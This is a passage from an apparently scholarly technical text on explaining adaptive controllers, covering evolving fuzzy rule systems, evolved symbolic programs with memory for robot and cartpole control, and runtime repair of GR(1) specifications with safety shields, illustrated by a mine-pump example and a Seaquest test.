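Moving a set works for gradual changes but not for a reading far from every set. At 40 degrees, membership in "hot" is about 0.00000002 and membership in "warm" is smaller still. The hot rule therefore gets almost the whole share, and a trace that lists only shares would show "hot, 100 per cent". That trace would look as certain as one at 28 degrees, even though the controller has no data from readings near 40.

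An evolving system responds to such a reading by adding a rule centred on it. Common triggers are a large output error, a large distance from the existing centres, or a best membership below some minimum $\varepsilon$. A single faulty reading could also trigger a new rule, so the eFuMo algorithm waits until several consecutive readings, usually 5 to 10, meet the trigger condition. Škrjanc and colleagues reason that if one false alarm has probability $P$, then $N$ in a row have probability $P^N$. With $P$ at one in ten and $N$ at 5, that is one in 100,000. This assumes independent errors, but a sensor stuck at 40 degrees would repeat the same error and still trigger a new rule. The wait also delays the rule for a real fire.

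The new rule also needs a starting output before it has learned anything. Gu and colleagues use the average of the existing rules' outputs. The fan would then run at 55 per cent at 40 degrees, slower than at 28. Another system, DENFIS, copies the nearest rule, which would give 80 per cent. The only justification for either number is the method that produced it.

Over time, fuzzy sets can drift together until two rules apply to the same inputs. PANFIS, which Pratama, Za'in and Pardede (2018) extend in *Evolving Large-Scale Data Stream Analytics based on Scalable PANFIS*, merges fuzzy sets when their similarity is at least 0.8. Merging makes sense if the rules have similar outputs. Averaging the fan's two rules, however, would leave one rule at 55 per cent. The wording would be clear again, but the controller would no longer distinguish warm air from hot. To avoid this, some algorithms also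 compare the rules' output formulas before merging.

Pratama and colleagues trained separate models on parts of HEPMASS, a benchmark data set for classification, then selected the best rules and merged them. Accuracy was 82.8 per cent with 50 rules selected but fell to 62.2 per cent with 55. When they first removed rules that rested on very little data, the fall was smaller, from 83.5 to 77.3 per cent. Although the task was classification rather than control, the results show that a few poor rules can sharply reduce a merged model's accuracy.

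To keep the rule set small, the algorithm also removes rules that it rarely uses. One method gives each rule an activity factor

$$2^{-\psi (h - h_a)}$$

where $h$ is the current step, $h_a$ is the last step at which the rule was active, and $\psi$ sets the rate of decay. With one reading a minute and $\psi = 0.001$, the factor halves about every 17 hours. A rule that increases ventilation during a methane leak would fall below a thousandth after a quiet week, and the algorithm could delete the rule the miners most need. Škrjanc and colleagues warn about this with seasonal behaviour, and add that in detecting anomalies, an idle rule may matter more than a busy one. An engineer can exempt such rules from deletion, but has to know in advance which they are.

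### A robot on bumps, grass and slopes

Gu and colleagues tested their controller on a Pioneer 3DX, a small wheeled robot, which had to drive towards an obstacle and stop half a metre from it. One indoor course had a soft bump and another had two. Outdoors, the robot drove from grass onto brick, and then down one slope and up another.

Each rule is a small PID controller, which sets its command from the current error (here, the distance still to go), the accumulated error and the change in error. Each rule's condition is a "data cloud", a group of past readings with no predefined shape. An ordinary PID controller drives for the first ten steps to provide initial data. The evolving controller then takes over, updating its outputs at every step and adding, merging or removing rules as needed.

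One baseline was the same PID controller with fixed settings, and the other was a Takagi-Sugeno controller with five fixed rules. Gu and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs and report that the evolving controller brought the error to zero in far fewer steps on all four courses. They show the errors as curves, without a summary number or a measure of variation between runs.

They also plotted the number of rules during one run over the single bump, and printed the final rules to illustrate how transparent the controller is. It ended with ten rules. This is the first:

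$$\text{if } x \approx (2.65,\ 4.38,\ 0.88) \text{ then } u = 0.2171\,\epsilon - 0.0017\,\Sigma + 0.0076\,\Delta + 0.0761$$

The three numbers in the condition are the error in metres, the accumulated error and the change in error, and $u$ is the command to the robot. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the condition contains no words. Seven of the ten rules are centred in the first half metre of a journey of about 2.7 metres. Their output formulas are also nearly the same, with the coefficient of the error ranging only from 0.2074 to 0.2171. At the centre of the first rule, replacing its output formula with the tenth rule's would change the command by less than 4 per cent. A single rule would have done nearly the same job and been far easier to read.

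The printed rules also suggest a reason why the evolving controller was faster. Every rule adds a constant of about 0.05 to 0.08 to the command. The fixed PID controller has no constant, so the robot slows down as the distance shrinks. About 0.34 metres from the stopping point, the tenth rule gives a command of 0.12 and the fixed controller gives 0.07. Maintaining speed risked little because the robot stopped automatically if it passed the target. Adding the same constant to the fixed controller might have removed much of the difference, but Gu and colleagues did not test this.

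Other evolving controllers have run real equipment. Gu and colleagues cite the robust evolving cloud-based controller (RECCo), which another group used on a heat exchanger. But many results come only from simulation, including those for the aircraft controller in *Generic Evolving Self-Organizing Neuro-Fuzzy Control of Bio-inspired Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018).

### Enforcing interpretability while the controller runs

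According to *Special issue on interpretable fuzzy systems*, many people, including some specialists, wrongly believe that a fuzzy system is interpretable however its designers built it. Ten printed rules with almost the same output illustrate the mistake. Lughofer's *On-line Assurance of Interpretability Criteria in Evolving Fuzzy Systems* examines more specific criteria. An algorithm can enforce some of them after each reading, though this usually involves a trade-off.

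| Criterion | What the algorithm can do online | Likely cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability: sets differ enough to deserve separate names | Merge overlapping sets or push them apart | High if the rules need different outputs |
| Simplicity: few rules with few conditions | Merge and remove rules | Low for duplicates, high for rare but necessary rules |
| Consistency: similar conditions don't lead to contradictory outputs | Compare every pair of rules (45 pairs for ten rules) | Can smooth over a real, sharp change in the process |
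| Coverage and completeness: every reading belongs to some set | Add a rule when the best membership falls below $\varepsilon$ | Usually none, but the rule set grows and may include rules for faulty readings |
| Importance of inputs | Update a weight between 0 and 1 for each input | Low, unless the algorithm drops an input that matters again later |
| Importance of rules | Track each rule's age and use | None for measuring, but deletion can lose needed rules |
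| Meaning of outputs | Use named sets or constants as outputs | Coarser control than with formulas |

Two of these criteria, coverage and distinguishability, conflict. Between neighbouring sets of equal width, coverage is poorest where the curves cross, and the height of that crossing is also a standard measure of their overlap. If coverage requires a membership of at least 0.3 everywhere and distinguishability allows an overlap of at most 0.5, the crossing must stay between those values. The original "warm" and "hot" cross at 0.32 and meet both criteria. After the hot spell they cross at 0.75, so they still cover every temperature between them but overlap too much. Moving them apart again would make the two words distinct but undo part of what the controller had learned.

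*Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, 2026) offers evidence that fuzzy sets can be kept distinct with little loss of accuracy. Its training method alternates between reducing the prediction error and moving neighbouring sets towards a chosen separation. In about 5,000 experiments on nine data sets, the method consistently reached that separation with competitive accuracy. But it goes over the same data many times and checks its progress on separate data before stopping. A controller that processes each reading only once, on a process that may be changing, can do neither.

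Making a rule base simpler can also make it harder to express in readable words. Suppose the fan should respond to a combination of heat and humidity, so the relevant region runs diagonally across the two inputs. Ordinary rules, with separate conditions for temperature and humidity, need several overlapping boxes to cover it. Some evolving systems use a single rotated ellipse instead, which is compact and accurate but doesn't match a phrase like "warm and humid". An algorithm can project the ellipse back onto the two inputs to recover terms like "warm" and "humid". According to Pratama and colleagues, those projections often overlap, so the algorithm has to merge them.

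*Improving the Interpretability of Support Vector Machines-based Fuzzy Rules* (2014) requires consistent rules to agree with prior knowledge as well as with each other. An algorithm can find two rules with similar conditions and opposite outputs, but it can't detect that slowing the fan at 40 degrees is dangerous unless someone has recorded that fact in a form it can use.

Škrjanc and colleagues describe systems that keep every input in the calculation but hide those with low weights when showing the rules to an operator. Hiding them makes the displayed rules shorter, and keeping them in the calculation lets an input regain importance without any restructuring. But the operator sees a different rule from the one that ran. An input with a weight of 0.05 can still change a close decision, and the displayed explanation would omit it.

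As a compromise, some systems give each rule two outputs, a formula for accuracy and a fuzzy set for interpretation. The set can also show how uncertain the output is, since a wide set means that the rule's past data varied a lot. None of these criteria measures whether people understand the rules, which requires studies with readers.

### Testing a change before it takes effect

Leite and colleagues consider it risky to let a controller evolve from scratch while it is running a process, especially if the process is unstable without control. They suggest letting a conservative controller run the process while the evolving one learns by observation. Other safeguards are human supervision and limits on the conditions the controller may explore and the commands it may give. For the fan, a minimum speed of 70 per cent whenever the temperature is above 28 degrees would prevent the slowdown to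 68 per cent, regardless of how adaptation changed the definition of "warm".

Formal guarantees are harder to get. Škrjanc and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the field still lacked theorems on when it is safe to change a controller's parameters and structure at the same time. Some particular designs are exceptions. For example, Leite and colleagues cite a 2015 controller with limits on its commands and a formal proof of stability.

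Their main proposal for interpretability is that the controller should first test structural changes, such as new rules, in "shadow mode", a separate simulation that can't affect the process, or submit them to a person for review. The simulation relies on a model of the process, but the process has probably just changed if the controller needs a new rule. Human review takes time, and a robot that crosses a room in one short run can't stop for it at every new rule. A fan in a mine might be able to wait, as long as a fixed fallback rule keeps the air moving.

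The proposal also doesn't cover the three-degree move of "warm", which involved no change in structure. A controller could store the approved centre and width of each set and treat any move beyond a stated limit as an edit that needs approval. With a limit of one degree, "warm" would have reached the limit at the tenth reading of 28 degrees, with an overlap with "hot" of 0.46, and stayed there until someone approved a further move.

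## Symbolic programs that carry memory and switch their own code

A controller can adapt without any change to its text. The mine pump does this with one stored bit, which controls whether it runs when the sump is half full. Larger programs store hundreds of numbers between steps and use them to determine which of their lines run next, so the same sensor readings can lead to different actions.

*EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents write controllers, gives the general form:

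$$(a_t, h_{t+1}) = \mu(o_t, h_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the controller observes at step $t$, $h_t$ is its memory and $a_t$ is its action. The program $\mu$ is fixed. At each step it produces an action and a new memory, which it uses at the next step.

### How AutoRobotics-Zero writes a program

In *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023) used simulated evolution to find programs of this kind. Their system, AutoRobotics-Zero, writes code for a register machine, which has numbered memory slots and simple instructions. A typical instruction multiplies the numbers in two slots and stores the result in a third. Each program has two main parts, StartEpisode and GetAction. StartEpisode runs once and fills the memory with starting values. GetAction runs at every step. It reads the sensors, updates the memory, which carries over from step to step,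 and sets the action.

A program can also have up to six extra functions, each of which runs only if one number is smaller than another. Each function has its own memory, which also persists. Because the numbers in these comparisons keep changing, different functions can run at different steps. The program only runs or skips code it already contains, although Kelly and colleagues describe this as altering the control code on the fly.

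The search starts with random programs and tests each in a simulator. It then copies the better ones with changes, such as swapping a function between two programs or inserting, deleting or altering an instruction at random. Deletions are twice as likely as insertions, which helps keep programs short. The search also adjusts the starting values. The search ends before deployment. After that, only the memory's contents and the path through the code can change. The running program receives no reward and no signal that something has broken.

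Each of these lines survived because programs that contained it scored well or because it did no harm, not because anyone chose it for a reason. A check of recorded supports, like the one for edits to the pump's rules, would therefore return "unknown" for every line.

### A robot that loses a leg

Kelly and colleagues tested the system on a simulation of the Laikago, a four-legged robot. The program reads 37 numbers about the robot's joints and body and sets target angles for 12 motors. The robot has to walk at one metre per second for ten seconds. At a random moment, all the joints of one randomly chosen leg go limp.

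At each step the robot earned one point, minus twice its deviation from the target speed and minus the size of the change in its commands. The search also counted how many steps the robot survived. These aims conflict because the safest response to damage is to stand still, so the search gave a score of zero to any program whose robot survived more than 400 steps but earned fewer than 50 points.

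Kelly and colleagues compared the evolved program with two neural networks, a feed-forward network without memory and a recurrent network, which keeps a memory between steps. For each leg failure, the evolved program had the highest average reward over 100 test episodes. In the sample runs they plotted, it was the only controller that never fell, though it struggled to move forward after the front-left leg failed. The feed-forward network coped only with the loss of the back-right leg, and the recurrent network fell whenever a leg failed.

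The result depended on the conditional functions, since no search without them found a program that could cope with the loss of any leg. Finding a good program also took 20 repeats of the search. The neural networks were limited to a million training trials because of the time they took. Nobody ran the program on a physical robot.

Neural controllers have since improved. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes a neural network that uses recent sensor history to choose its actions. It kept a physical four-legged robot working after three kinds of damage it had not been trained on. So the 2023 comparison is no longer good evidence that evolved programs handle damage better than neural networks, and the programs' main remaining advantage is that people can read them.

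### Under 40 lines, but 608 starting values

The winning program has fewer than 40 lines, but its behaviour also depends on its starting memory of 608 values (16 single numbers and 16 lists of 37 numbers). The program is much smaller than the feed-forward network, which has more than 2,500 parameters, and the recurrent one, which has more than 9,000, but it is still far too large for a person to work through by hand.

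Kelly and colleagues did work out how the sensor readings enter the program. One line multiplies each of the 37 readings by a weight and adds the results to get a single number, s12. The program then compares s12 with two other numbers, s7 and s15. The two comparisons have four possible combined results, so the program reduces all its sensor readings to one of four labels at each step.

Both s7 and s15 rise and fall in a steady rhythm, much like the nerve circuits that drive walking in animals. When a leg fails, s12 changes, but s7 and s15 hardly do. The four labels follow a regular pattern while the robot is intact, and a failure disrupts it in a way that depends on which leg failed. The motor commands change almost immediately.

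It is unclear how the disrupted pattern produces the right commands. Kelly and colleagues conjecture that it acts as a signal for the adaptive response, and leave a full analysis to later work. The code has no variable for a broken leg, so a trace could list every comparison the program made after the failure without showing what had gone wrong.

Code like this is easy to misread. For example, deleting the third line of GetAction could change how the robot responds to its sensors, even though the line looks safe to delete. When its condition holds, the line calls a function and stores two results, which later lines overwrite before anything uses them. But the function also stores some numbers for its next call, and that call can set one of the weights on the sensor readings. The age condition in MYCIN's alcoholism rule was similarly easy to misread, but Clancey could ask the people who had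 written it.

### Four lines that balance a pole

The second test produced a program that people can analyse much more fully. In Cataclysmic Cartpole, a cart moves along a track to keep a pole balanced while the physics changes. The track can tilt by up to 15 degrees, the motor's strength can vary from half to double, and friction can build up in the joint. These changes are sudden in one version and gradual in the other. The sensor measures the pole's angle relative to the cart, so on a tilted track a reading of zero no longer means the pole is upright.

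The evolved programs kept the pole up almost perfectly under sudden changes and clearly outperformed the recurrent network. Under gradual changes, the best recurrent network outperformed them when the track tilted and did at least as well on everything else.

Kelly and colleagues also evolved programs that had to wipe their memory at every step. These programs failed when all the gradual changes happened together, but some succeeded under sudden changes, which surprised the team. A program without memory always responds to the same readings in the same way, so it can't adapt. Succeeding under a sudden change is therefore weak evidence of adaptation. A fixed response may be good enough both before and after the change.

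One of the programs with memory, which evolved on the gradual task, amounts to four updates that run in order at every step:

$$\begin{aligned} s_0 &\leftarrow u + a\,s_2 \\ s_1 &\leftarrow s_1 + s_0 + V \cdot o + b\,u \\ s_2 &\leftarrow c\,s_1 + s_0 \\ u &\leftarrow W \cdot o + s_0 \end{aligned}$$

Here $o$ holds four readings: the cart's position, the pole's angle and the speed of each. $V \cdot o$ is a weighted sum of these readings, and $W \cdot o$ is another with different weights. The values $a$, $b$ and $c$ and the four weights in each of $V$ and $W$ make 11 fixed numbers in total. The push on the cart is $u$, which keeps its value from the previous step until the last line.

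The last line calculates the new push from $s_0$ and the current readings. It multiplies the cart's position by 0, the pole's angle by 0.365, the cart's speed by 2.878 and the pole's speed by 2.799. The second line adds the latest readings, with different weights, to a running total in $s_1$. The third line passes part of this total to $s_2$, which affects the push at the next step.

This resembles the PID controllers in the wheeled robot's rules. The pole's angle acts as the error, its speed as the change in error, and $s_1$ as the accumulated error. Kelly and colleagues show that the program is a generalised PID controller. If $s(t)$ contains the readings and the previous push, and we leave out the effect of the starting memory, then

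$$u(t) = p \cdot s(t) + \sum_k v_k \cdot \int_0^t e^{-\omega_k (t-\tau)}\, s(\tau)\, d\tau$$

The first term responds to the present. Each integral is a running total of past values, in which older values fade at a rate $\omega_k$ specific to that integral. An ordinary PID controller has a single running total with no fading, so an old error counts as much in it as a recent one.

To explain a push, an analyst needs to know how quickly the influence of old readings fades. Kelly and colleagues state that one of the totals in the four-line program carries over completely from each step to the next. But by their printed constants, only about 97 per cent carries over, so an old reading loses half its influence after roughly 25 steps.

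The push depends on $s_2$ as well as on the code and the readings. Suppose the cart is motionless at the centre, the pole is motionless and its angle reads zero, so every reading is 0, and the previous push was 0.5. If $s_2$ is 0, the next push is also 0.5. If $s_2$ is 1, the next push is 0.5 − 0.549, or about −0.05, a slight push the other way.

### Memory written as equations

A year later, de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024), in *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming*, evolved controllers whose memory is a few variables, each with an equation for how fast it changes. In one task, the controller had to push a mass on a spring to a target position $x^*$. A noisy sensor reported the position $y$ but not the speed. The best program without memory set the push $u$ to

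$$u = 0.75x^* - 0.11$$

which ignores the sensor entirely. The best program with memory was

$$u = 0.45(m_1 + x^*), \qquad \dot m_1 = 2m_2 - u + x^*, \qquad \dot m_2 = -m_2 - 0.99u + y$$

where a dot means "rate of change". It scored −63, compared with −903 for the program without memory and −73 for a neural network (higher is better). The sensor reading affects only $m_2$, which gradually changes $m_1$, which in turn changes the push. A trace that gave the current reading as the reason for the current push would be wrong, because the reading hasn't affected the push yet.

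Adding memory did not reliably improve the programs. When the spring's stiffness and friction varied between trials, many of the 20 evolutionary runs produced a program with memory that beat every program without it, but other runs produced programs that did worse than all of those without memory. The same happened when the programs had to control the temperature of a simulated chemical reactor. De Vries and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the much larger number of programs the search has to explore when it includes memory.

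The researchers could explain their best reactor program in some detail. From its equations, they concluded that one memory variable settles at 2.92 and scales the response, while the other tracks the gap between the temperature and its target. To check this interpretation, they plotted both variables while they changed the target, warmed the incoming chemicals and quadrupled the sensor noise. The first variable did settle at 2.92, and the second reacted strongly whenever the target changed.

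Reading the equations can also show which memory variables have no effect on the output. In a program for swinging up a two-link pendulum, this was true of two of the three. An explanation that listed all three would make the one that matters harder to find.

### Paths that change with use

Later work has made the path through the code depend on the controller's experience. Naqvi (2025), in *Neuroplasticity in Genetic Programming Agents for Adaptive and Continual Decision Making*, a thesis that Kelly supervised, builds controllers from teams of small programs. Each program in a team makes a bid. In the standard version, the highest bidder chooses the action or passes the decision to another team. Naqvi's version chooses the program with the highest weight, and the weights change at every decision. In the first team, the update is

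$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - w)$$

where $w$ is a program's weight, $y$ is its bid, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. For example, program A might bid 0.6 and program B 0.4 at every step, with starting weights of 0.3 and 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. Program A always makes the higher bid, but its weight doesn't overtake B's until the seventh step. At the sixth step, an explanation based on the bids would name the wrong program.

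Naqvi tested this on a simulated four-legged robot with a different leg disabled in each episode. The best controller with changing weights scored 599, compared with 549 for the best standard one, but the median scores were almost equal. In another test, Naqvi disabled a leg on a robot whose controller had evolved with all four legs working. The controller scored higher on average when its weights could change than when its bids alone chose the program, but the results varied widely, and in some episodes the robot walked backwards.

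These weights carry over from one episode to the next, so what the robot does in its fortieth episode can depend on the previous 39. *Optimizing Genetic Programming Agents with TPG and Memory Structures* (Djavaherpour, 2025) starts with a related problem: all the controllers in a population shared one memory, so a poor controller could write values that misled the others. Clearing the memory at the start of each episode improved performance on three standard control tasks. It also makes behaviour easier to explain, because nothing stored before the last reset can affect a decision.

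By 2026, some researchers were using coding agents to search for programs. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) requires every generated controller to be transparent enough for a specialist in fluid dynamics to inspect. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) compares a coding agent with a systematic search through possible programs. Unlike random mutation, a coding agent can give a program's variables meaningful names, but those names don't show what values the variables held when the controller acted.

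### What to add to the code

To explain one action of such a controller, an engineer needs the sensor readings, the contents of the memory before that step, and the path the program took. A computer can reconstruct the path from the other two, but a person usually can't. GetAction in the robot's program has 19 lines that begin with "if", and each can run or be skipped, so there are up to $2^{19}$ (about 524,000) possible paths. A list of the conditions that held would show which path the program took.

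Operators also need to understand what the memory contents mean. A reactor operator can understand "the gap between temperature and target was large", but a robot operator learns little from "s15 was below s12". *Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory under Partial Observability* (2026) avoids this problem by storing memory as explicit, timestamped facts. At each step, its controller chooses a readable rule for what to keep, retrieve or forget. An engineer can trace which rule it chose but not why, because a neural network learned how to choose between the rules.

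Explaining how the memory came to hold those values means looking at earlier steps, and how far back to look depends on how quickly old readings lose their influence. In the pole-balancing program, a reading retains less than 2 per cent of its influence after 150 steps, so a short log of readings and pushes would cover nearly everything. The pump's single bit doesn't fade, so if the water has stayed between the two marks for a month, the pump is on or off because of a reading from a month ago.

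## Repairing logical rules when an assumption about the environment fails

A stored bit lets the pump's actions depend on past events, but memory doesn't help when methane and high water occur together. The pump's two guarantees then require opposite actions, so the requirements have to change. If engineers have written them as logical formulas, a program can search for a change, prove that some controller can meet the new requirements, and build that controller while the mine is operating.

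### From formulas to a controller

Synthesis tools can build a controller directly from assumptions and guarantees like the pump's, which together form an assume-guarantee specification. They often use GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic whose name stands for "generalised reactivity of rank 1":

$$\Big(\theta^e \wedge G\rho^e \wedge \bigwedge_i GF J^e_i\Big) \rightarrow \Big(\theta^s \wedge G\rho^s \wedge \bigwedge_j GF J^s_j\Big)$$

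The left side describes the environment, and the right side describes the controller. On each side, $\theta$ gives the starting conditions, $\rho$ limits what can happen from one step to the next, and each $J$ is a condition that must hold infinitely often. $F$ means "eventually", so $GF$ means "at every step, eventually". The pump's four formulas all belong to the $\rho$ parts.

A synthesis tool treats the specification as a game. At each step the environment picks any sensor readings that the assumptions allow, and the controller responds with an action. The tool computes the *winning region*, the set of states from which the controller can meet its guarantees whatever the environment does. If the game starts inside that region, the specification is *realisable* and the tool produces a controller. Otherwise it produces a *counter-strategy*, a way for the environment to force a failure.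 Without assumption 2, the counter-strategy against the pump is a single move in which the water rises and methane enters.

The restriction to GR(1) makes this practical because synthesis time then grows only polynomially with the size of the game, whereas for unrestricted temporal logic it can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification.

Benjamin (2020) explains in *Learning policies for specification updates at runtime* that designers add assumptions to rule out the ways the environment could obstruct the controller. They usually expect these obstructions to be rare.

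### Shields

A synthesised controller picks one action in every state. A shield is built on the same winning region but lets another program, usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, propose each action. The shield allows the action if it meets the guarantees and keeps the system inside the winning region. Otherwise, it substitutes one that does both.

Assumption 2 allows three situations in the mine, and in two of them the pump's shield permits only one action. In the third, when the water is low and the air is clean, the network may pump or wait, so it can pump early while electricity is cheap. The three-line controller never pumps early because its last line turns the pump off in this situation.

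Shields are less effective for goals that must eventually be met, because they can keep such a goal reachable but can't make the network pursue it.

### Five steps from a violation to a new shield

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues combined a shield with a repair method that Buckworth and colleagues published in 2023.

1. **Detect the violation.** A checker compares every new state with the assumptions. At 03:10 both sensors read high, which contradicts assumption 2. The system pauses the network and keeps the trace of events up to that point.
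2. **Weaken the assumption.** A learning program, ILASP, looks for weaker assumptions that allow the trace. The simplest solution is to delete assumption 2.
3. **Test the guarantees.** A synthesis tool, Spectra, checks whether the original guarantees are still realisable. Here they are not, so it returns a counter-strategy.
4. **Weaken a guarantee.** ILASP looks for weaker guarantees that the counter-strategy doesn't defeat. Spectra tests them, and the two programs may go back and forth several times. Guarantee 1 ends up as $G((\text{highwater} \wedge \neg\text{methane}) \rightarrow X\,\text{pump})$.
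5. **Synthesise again.** Spectra computes the new winning region, and the network resumes under the new shield.

The second and fourth steps use inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples or revises existing rules to fit them. It searches through formulas, whereas the fuzzy controllers' learning algorithms mostly adjust numbers. An engineer limits the search by setting, for instance, how many rules it may add and how long they can be. Benjamin points out that these limits are hard to choose, because tight ones may exclude every solution and loose ones may make the search too slow to run during operation. The search also favours the smallest change, which may not be realisable. He therefore trained a separate program, before deployment, to choose the limits for each kind of violation.

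The pause in the first step is harmless in a simulation, but in a real mine the water would keep rising, so an operator would need a fixed fallback until the repair finishes, such as keeping the pump off whenever methane is present. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues acknowledge that the exchange between the learner and the synthesis tool could become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

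### Choosing what to give up

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues weaken guarantee 1 because they judge pumping in methane to be highly dangerous, a danger the formulas don't express. The later paper by Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel recommends referring both candidate repairs to an expert, but that would take too long at 03:10, so the designers would have to decide beforehand which guarantees a program may change. Benjamin's system similarly lets users mark some assumptions as correct, and the program then doesn't change them even if a trace violates them.

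The size of the change also matters. When Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel allowed only deletions, the mine pump had two minimal repairs. Dropping the methane guarantee gave a controller that always pumped, and dropping the high-water guarantee gave one that never pumped. The second would let the mine flood every time it rained hard, to handle a combination of high water and methane that might happen once a year. Adding "and no methane" to the high-water guarantee affects only that combination. Their method can add a condition to the "if" part of a formula, add an alternative to the "then" part, or change "now" to "eventually".

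In another of their examples, a repair removes a guarantee unnecessarily. An arbiter is a chip component that decides which of two devices may use a shared connection. It must eventually grant every request, never give both devices access at once, and give neither access while it is inactive. Its designers assumed that it is always active, but it was then observed inactive. Buckworth's method deleted both the assumption and the guarantee about inactivity, so the new controller ignored whether the arbiter was active. Assuming instead that the arbiter always becomes active again would have preserved all the guarantees, because the controller can wait until then to grant requests.

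Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel also offer a second repair that keeps every guarantee. It assumes that whenever a device has access, the arbiter is active:

$$G((g_1 \vee g_2) \rightarrow a)$$

But the new assumption is logically equivalent to the guarantee it saves, $G(\neg a \rightarrow (\neg g_1 \wedge \neg g_2))$, so the repair keeps the guarantee by assuming that it holds. Counting the surviving guarantees would not reveal this, and the paper's method for ranking repairs would not either. That method combines the assumptions of all the candidates it finds. The circular assumption would stay in, because the combination is still consistent with what happened and stronger assumptions make guarantees easier to meet. A reviewer therefore has to check whether each new assumption is a fact about the environment.

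### The pump experiment

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues trained their networks for 200,000 steps in a simulated mine where assumption 2 held, then tested them in one where methane and high water could coincide. The reward subtracts penalties for electricity costs, pump switching and high water, so values closer to zero are better. The results for the networks are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds, with 20 test episodes per evaluation. An episode complies if it meets the repaired guarantees throughout.

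| Controller | Test reward | Episodes that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller from the original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Network without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Network with a static shield enforcing both original guarantees | −747 | 0% |
| Network with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Two networks trained under safety constraints | −780 and −691 | 1% each |

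(The table leaves out two shields that each enforced a single guarantee. Neither complied in any episode, and the paper's text and diagnostics disagree about which guarantee each one dropped.)

The static shield left the network's actions unrestricted whenever the two guarantees conflicted. It scored 18 points better than the adaptive shield, but with standard errors of 10 and 7 points, that difference could easily be due to chance. Compliance therefore seems to have reduced performance only slightly in this test. The two networks trained under safety constraints are a useful comparison because they complied fully during training. They had learned to be safe in a mine where assumption 2 held, and had no explicit assumption that a checker could find violated.

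The adaptive shield outscores the repaired fixed controller by a large margin, 253 points, but this gap doesn't measure the value of repairing rules at runtime. The fixed controller pumps only when it must, while the network can choose times that earn more reward. A fairer comparison would give the same network a shield built in advance from the repaired specification, but the pump experiment doesn't include one. The paper also calls the adaptive shield's reward near-optimal without reporting the best reward a compliant controller could achieve.

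Scoring against the repaired guarantees is reasonable, since no controller can meet the original ones when methane and high water coincide. But "perfect compliance" then depends on which guarantee the repair weakens. If the program had weakened the methane guarantee instead and been scored against that version, it could also have reached 100 per cent while running the pump with methane present.

The repaired guarantees also set no limit on how long the water may stay high. In the simulation, a spell of methane lasts four steps on average, and the heaviest inflow adds 2 units of water per step. At that rate, an average spell is long enough for the water to rise from 10 units, where it counts as high, to the sump's maximum of 18. A controller that leaves the pump off throughout complies with both guarantees.

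Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues tried to close this gap by adding the goal that high water must always clear eventually. The synthesis tool rejected the goal because methane could stay in the mine for ever. The researchers had to add the assumption that the air is repeatedly free of methane for two steps in a row, which is long enough to pump. This is a benefit of synthesis, because a designer writing the controller by hand could have made the same assumption without noticing.

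The new assumption is difficult to monitor, though, because no finite log can show that it is false. However long methane has lasted, it could still clear later. The checker can only warn that the methane has not cleared for a long time. In the simulation, about one methane spell in 300 lasts more than 20 steps, so a warning after 20 steps would sometimes be a false alarm.

### A submarine that uses oxygen too fast

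The second test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The original specification assumes that oxygen falls by one unit per step. In the test game, it fell by two units per step once it reached 48.

The repair log records which assumption broke, the state in which it broke, and that the guarantees had become unrealisable. It also records that the program removed the assumption and the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels.

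The submarine's oxygen limit explains that choice. The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step and holds 64 units of oxygen. The third diver is at a depth of 68, so a return trip takes 34 steps. That trip uses 34 units of oxygen at the normal rate but 68 at the faster rate, which the specification treats as permanent once it starts. The second diver is at a depth of 44, and a return trip uses 44 units even at the faster rate. The log is a trace explanation of the repair and includes none of this, so a reader has to work out the justification.

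Over five training runs, the adaptive shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in every test episode, while networks with the old shields almost always ran out. Average reward with the adaptive shield fell from 225 in training to 59 in the test, and with a shield built in advance from the repaired specification it fell from 262 to 76. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues attribute the fall to the harder game and to the network's limited ability to transfer what it had learned. The 17-point difference between the two test scores is smaller than its standard error of about 25, so knowing about the faster rate beforehand brought no clear advantage. The two networks trained under safety constraints also never ran out of oxygen, but they earned only 20 to 22 points.

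The compliance score in this test covers only the oxygen guarantee, because a shield can't enforce rescues. Removing two rescue goals therefore didn't affect the score, and a submarine that stayed near the surface and rescued nobody could also have scored 100 per cent.

The full specification also helped the program a good deal. It already contained a variable for the faster rate, a rule that oxygen then falls by two units, and, for each oxygen level, a separate assumption that the faster rate doesn't start at that level. The program deleted one of those assumptions; it did not infer that oxygen could fall twice as fast. If a leak had drained three units per step, no rule in the specification would have described it.

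### What the shield leaves unexplained

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues describe the changes to the specification as human-readable and argue that they improve interpretability and trust, but they did not test this with readers. The repaired high-water guarantee is easy to read and only one phrase longer than the original, but the Seaquest specification has 25 yes-or-no variables, with oxygen and depth written as binary digits.

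The rules also do not explain everything the controller does. In the pump test, the adaptive shield overrode the network in 19 per cent of steps. The guarantees fully explain those actions, because blocking "on" leaves only "off". In the remaining steps, the shield let the network's proposal through. Sometimes the guarantees required that action anyway. But if the pump started at 02:50 with low water and clean air, the guarantees show only that starting was allowed, and the reason it started lies in the network's weights.

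When more than two actions are available, the shield's rules only partly explain even an override, because several safe actions may remain and the shield then picks one at random or by the network's ranking. A log of such a system should record the action the network proposed, the actions the shield allowed and the action finally taken.

### After many repairs

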